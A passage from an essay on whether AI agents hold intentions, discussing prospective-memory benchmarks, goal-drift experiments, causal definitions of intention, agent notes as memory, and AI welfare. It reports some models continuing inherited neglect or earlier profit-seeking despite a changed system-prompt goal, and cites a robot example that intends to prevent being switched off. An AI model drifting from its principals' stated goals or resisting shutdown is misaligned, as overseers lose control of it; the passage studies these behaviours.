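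This matters for Ana's agent because each time it wakes up, it in effect takes over from an earlier run. The February run inherits January's records, which may come from a weaker model if the agent has since been upgraded. A person who still intends to finish her thesis and finds that she has written nothing since Christmas has a reason to catch up. Some of the models treated a record of neglect more like a pattern to continue.

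In another experiment, the prompt told the agent to reduce emissions first and switch to profit once it had passed a threshold. After 32 steps of the first phase, several models detected that the threshold had been passed and put all their new money into profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they already had. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, since the prompt required the agent to use its whole budget. On Schwitzgebel's account, these models might partly have the new goal.

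### Remembering to act later

Ana's agent also has to wait until the supervisor approves the last chapter before arranging the binding, and then remember to do it. Several research groups have adapted psychologists' tests of this kind of memory, called prospective memory, to language models.

In the simplest version, the delay lasts only as long as one answer. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three models more than 8,000 prompts with formatting instructions, such as to end with a particular phrase. The models followed these instructions 2 to 21 per cent less often when they also had to solve a problem. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end the answer and hardly at all for instructions to avoid something.

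*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used longer conversations. A user mentions a cello in the boot of the taxi, talks about other things, and then writes "I've arrived". The model passes if it reminds the user about the cello. When asked directly where the cello was, leading models were right about 98 per cent of the time in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. Reminding the user without being asked was harder. In the simplest cases, GPT-4.1 did so 73 per cent of the time in short conversations and 51 per cent of the time in conversations of 40,000 tokens.

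GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, gave 98 per cent of the needed reminders in short conversations and 93 per cent in long ones. But in short conversations where the user had already dealt with the problem, it gave no reminder only 44 per cent of the time. Nobody in these tests asks for a reminder, so giving one is more like Ana's noticing a poster than her remembering the dentist.

Storing the conversation as searchable notes reduced GPT-4.1's overall accuracy from 60 to 52 per cent. The software searched for notes that resembled the latest message, so it could miss a relevant remark about a cello when the message was "I've arrived". Li and Laird's delivery robots had the same problem, because they had to recall a goal to know when to search for it. A system that always kept the most important facts in the context scored 62 per cent.

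Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, tested explicit delayed tasks over a simulated week with 80 decision points. The agent got on with daily life and had to do 81 things at the right moment, such as take medicine at nine in the evening or book an appointment when a slot opened. It could see the clock and the inbox only by checking them. The score was

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of actions the agent took when they were due, FP the number it took when they were not due, and FN the number it missed. An agent that did eight of ten tasks on time, and four things it should not have done, would score 16/22, or 73 per cent. The table gives results for eight models. The last column is about tasks that the agent heard of on one day and had to do on another.

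| Set-up | Average score (%) | Actions not due, all models | Tasks from an earlier day done (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 |
| With a to-do list | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 |
| With reminders to check, if the agent wants them | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 |
| With automatic reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 |
| One agent coordinating three others | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 |

The best result was 79.1 per cent, for GPT-5.4 with optional reminders. Frequent reminders led the agents to do things that were not due. The to-do list reduced such mistakes but did not help with tasks from an earlier day. That may be chance, because the week had only seven of these tasks, and the first two rows differ by four tasks out of 56. All set-ups did badly when the agent had to think of checking somewhere other than the clock for the cue.

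Better notes can help a great deal. Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, store each pending intention as a goal, any condition for acting on it, a one-off or recurring label, and references to the messages that support it. They leave the action open until it is time to act. When a message arrives, the system assesses separately what the user wanted and whether the message means it is time to act. If a user has asked it to share some slides after approval, a discussion of revisions should lead it to retrieve the request but not yet share the slides. Once the agent has shared them, the system removes the intention, which guards against repeats like the mistaken key presses in psychologists' experiments. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the simulated week rose from 52 to 76 per cent, and the share of tasks it missed fell from 57 to 25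 per cent.

### Whether the agent intends anything

An agent could score perfectly on all these tests without intending anything, if intending requires more than behaviour. Arike and colleagues attribute goals to the agent because doing so produces useful predictions, an approach they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They make no claims about the agent's internal states.

Some philosophers think such predictions are good evidence of real attitudes. According to interpretationism, for an agent to have certain beliefs and desires is for them to make the best sense of its behavior. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* If Ana's agent spends five months following up with the supervisor, moving appointments and refusing jobs that would use up its time, the simplest interpretation is that it wants the thesis submitted and believes these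 steps will help.

Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents such as Park's townspeople have beliefs and desires on several leading theories. If a desire is a stored representation with the right role in planning, these agents qualify because their software plans using stored sentences that describe their goals. If a desire is a set of dispositions, the agents have many of the right ones. Ana's agent would match most rows of the multi-track table for Ana's own intention. It finds gaps in the plan, does what is due and can tell Ana's aunt when Ana will submit. But it may not be dismayed when the archive closes, and Schwitzgebel counts feelings among the relevant dispositions, so on his account the match would be partial.

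Murray Shanahan has warned against describing language models with words like "believes" and "intends". A sceptic can point out that the model produces whatever text is likely to come next. Given a note about Ana's thesis, it writes as a diligent assistant would, but given a different text it would write as a lazy one would. This is a good reason to deny that the weights contain the goal, but a weaker reason to deny that the whole agent has it, since the agent includes the note.

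The experiments on inherited drift give the sceptic better evidence, because some models continued a pattern of behaviour that conflicted with a goal still in their instructions, although GPT-5.1 resisted the pattern.

Another objection is that the goal belongs to Ana rather than to her agent. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes autonomous agents from delegated ones, which act for someone else under a mandate that person can withdraw. Ana's agent is delegated. But a nurse who turns a patient every two hours on a doctor's orders intends to turn the patient, even though the doctor set that aim and can cancel it. Ferreira also argues that a system can have a model, a memory, tools, a planner and goals without being an agent in the full sense, because these parts must work together so that the system acts when it should and otherwise holds back. GPT-5.2's pointless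 reminders were a failure to hold back.

### A causal test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that researchers can test on artificial agents. In the first version of the definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She intends their growth, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still burn down the garage if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

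People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look generous and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Outcomes can also depend on circumstances that the agent does not control. The final definition allows for both. An agent intends outcomes o in circumstances e by doing a if:

1. o is part of a set of outcomes y, and e is part of a set of circumstances w in which y comes about;
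2. some other action would be just as good as a if it were guaranteed to cause y in w;
3. no smaller sets than y and w would make it just as good.

The third condition keeps out side effects, such as the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives.

Suppose that in May Ana's agent emails the binder. If it would have been equally willing to do nothing, given a guarantee that the thesis would reach the university on time anyway, it sent the email in order to get the thesis submitted. The definition also covers the means to a goal. Ward and colleagues imagine a robot that fetches coffee and so intends to get the beans, work the machine and prevent people from switching the robot off before it has finished.

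*TriggerBench* comes close to applying this test. When the user has already taken the cello out of the taxi, the outcome a reminder would serve is guaranteed. GPT-5.2 often gave reminders in such cases, which counts against the claim that it gives them to prevent a loss. But intention depends on what the agent believes, and the model may not have registered that the user had dealt with the problem. Ward and colleagues show that a purely behavioural version of their definition agrees with the belief-based version only if the agent is robustly optimal, which roughly means that it makes the best choice even when circumstances change, and current language models do not meet that condition.

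Ward and colleagues' definition covers the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentions for the future. One could extend it to say that an idle agent intends to get the thesis submitted if, once awake, it would act with that intention. But this assumes that a standing intention is a disposition.

A later proposal, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), measures the degree to which an agent was able to influence an event. It also measures how close the agent's decisions came to those that would have made the event most likely, which it calls the "intention quotient". Investigators could use these measures after an accident to help decide who or what was responsible. Because the method can assess a whole series of decisions, it may suit a five-month goal better than a test of one action. However, it too applies only when the agent is deciding something.

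### Otto's notebook and the agent's notes

Clark and Chalmers's argument about Otto bears directly on the idle weeks. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, whereas Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, has to look up the address in his notebook. They hold that he believed the museum was there even before he looked. They point out that Otto always has the notebook with him, uses it regularly, can find things in it easily, and trusts what he finds. He also endorsed the information in the past, though they are less sure that this is necessary for belief.

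The agent's note has the first three features to a high degree, because the software loads it automatically and the model normally relies on it. So if the model has intentions while it is running, the argument gives us a reason to think that the agent keeps them between runs. The argument does not show that the model has intentions while it is running, because it starts from someone who already has a mind, as Otto did before he used a notebook.

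Grünbaum's worry about Leonard Shelby also applies more strongly to the note than to a BDI program. A BDI program's interpreter acts on an entry without working out what it means. A language model has to interpret its notes as text, as Shelby does, and could take "submit by June" for a goal, a report or somebody else's instruction. Labels in the context help to prevent such misreadings.

Suppose first that someone deletes the note in March, while the agent is idle. If nothing else mentions the thesis, the agent has lost its goal without reconsidering it, like Ana after a head injury. However, OpenAI explains that deleting what appears in ChatGPT's memory summary does not delete past chats, so an agent that could search those chats might recover the goal. A milder option, "Don't mention this again", makes the system refer to something less often without removing the source, which is more like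 masking a disposition. If someone deleted the note during a run, the goal would still be in the context, and the agent could keep pursuing it until the run ended.

Suppose someone secretly changes "June" to "September". At the next wake-up, the agent allows more time for the revisions and tells Ana's aunt that the thesis is due in September. On the constitution claim, the agent now intends to get the thesis submitted by September, because its dispositions have changed. This sounds odd because the agent never decided on September, but if a surgeon secretly altered Ana's brain so that she woke up intending to become a nurse, she would have that intention even though she had not formed it. On Clark and Chalmers's stricter conditions, the new entry would not count as the agent's, at least at first, because the agent never endorsed it.

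Alternatively, Ana may have a single intention to follow her calendar, and the agent may have a single goal of following its notes, which would come from training and be in the weights. Someone who altered the note would then have deceived the agent about what its goal required, without changing the goal. This description fits an agent that looks up its notes only when it has to. It fits less well if the note is in the context from the start of every run and affects decisions not obviously connected with the thesis, as Ana's intention to ring her aunt affects what she says about dinner.

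Menon and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. For the models that did not switch, the record of their own past actions mattered more than the stated goal. Altering only the official note might therefore fail to change what such an agent was trying to do. Bei and colleagues' system has some protection of a different kind, since it keeps references to the messages behind each intention and could compare "September" with what Ana wrote.

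Finally, someone could copy the note to another model. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can already do something similar by sharing a link to a scheduled task. If Ana's brother gives the note to his own agent, two agents will have the same goal, just as two people can both intend that a child get home safely. His agent may have no access to her files and no authority to act for her, in which case it would have the goal but hardly any means of reaching it.

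In the harder case, the developer replaces the model behind Ana's own agent but keeps the note, the scheduler and the mandate. If the intention is the stored record, it survives as long as the new model treats the record as a goal. On the constitution claim, it survives only if the new model gives the agent similar enough dispositions, and the takeover experiments show that this can fail. Ana could tell whether it had failed from what the agent did next, but not from the note, which would be the same either way.

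Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise these questions partly because the answers might have implications for welfare. On desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes better when the desires of the one living it are satisfied. If language agents have desires, these theories imply that Ana's agent would be better off when the thesis is submitted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems have a significant probability of having welfare now or soon, and that a system might have it without being conscious. Many people find the last claim hard to accept and would say that nothing can be good or bad for a thing that feels nothing. A desire theorist could also hold that only some desires count, such as those an agent would keep after reflection, and a goal that changes whenever somebody edits a file may not count.
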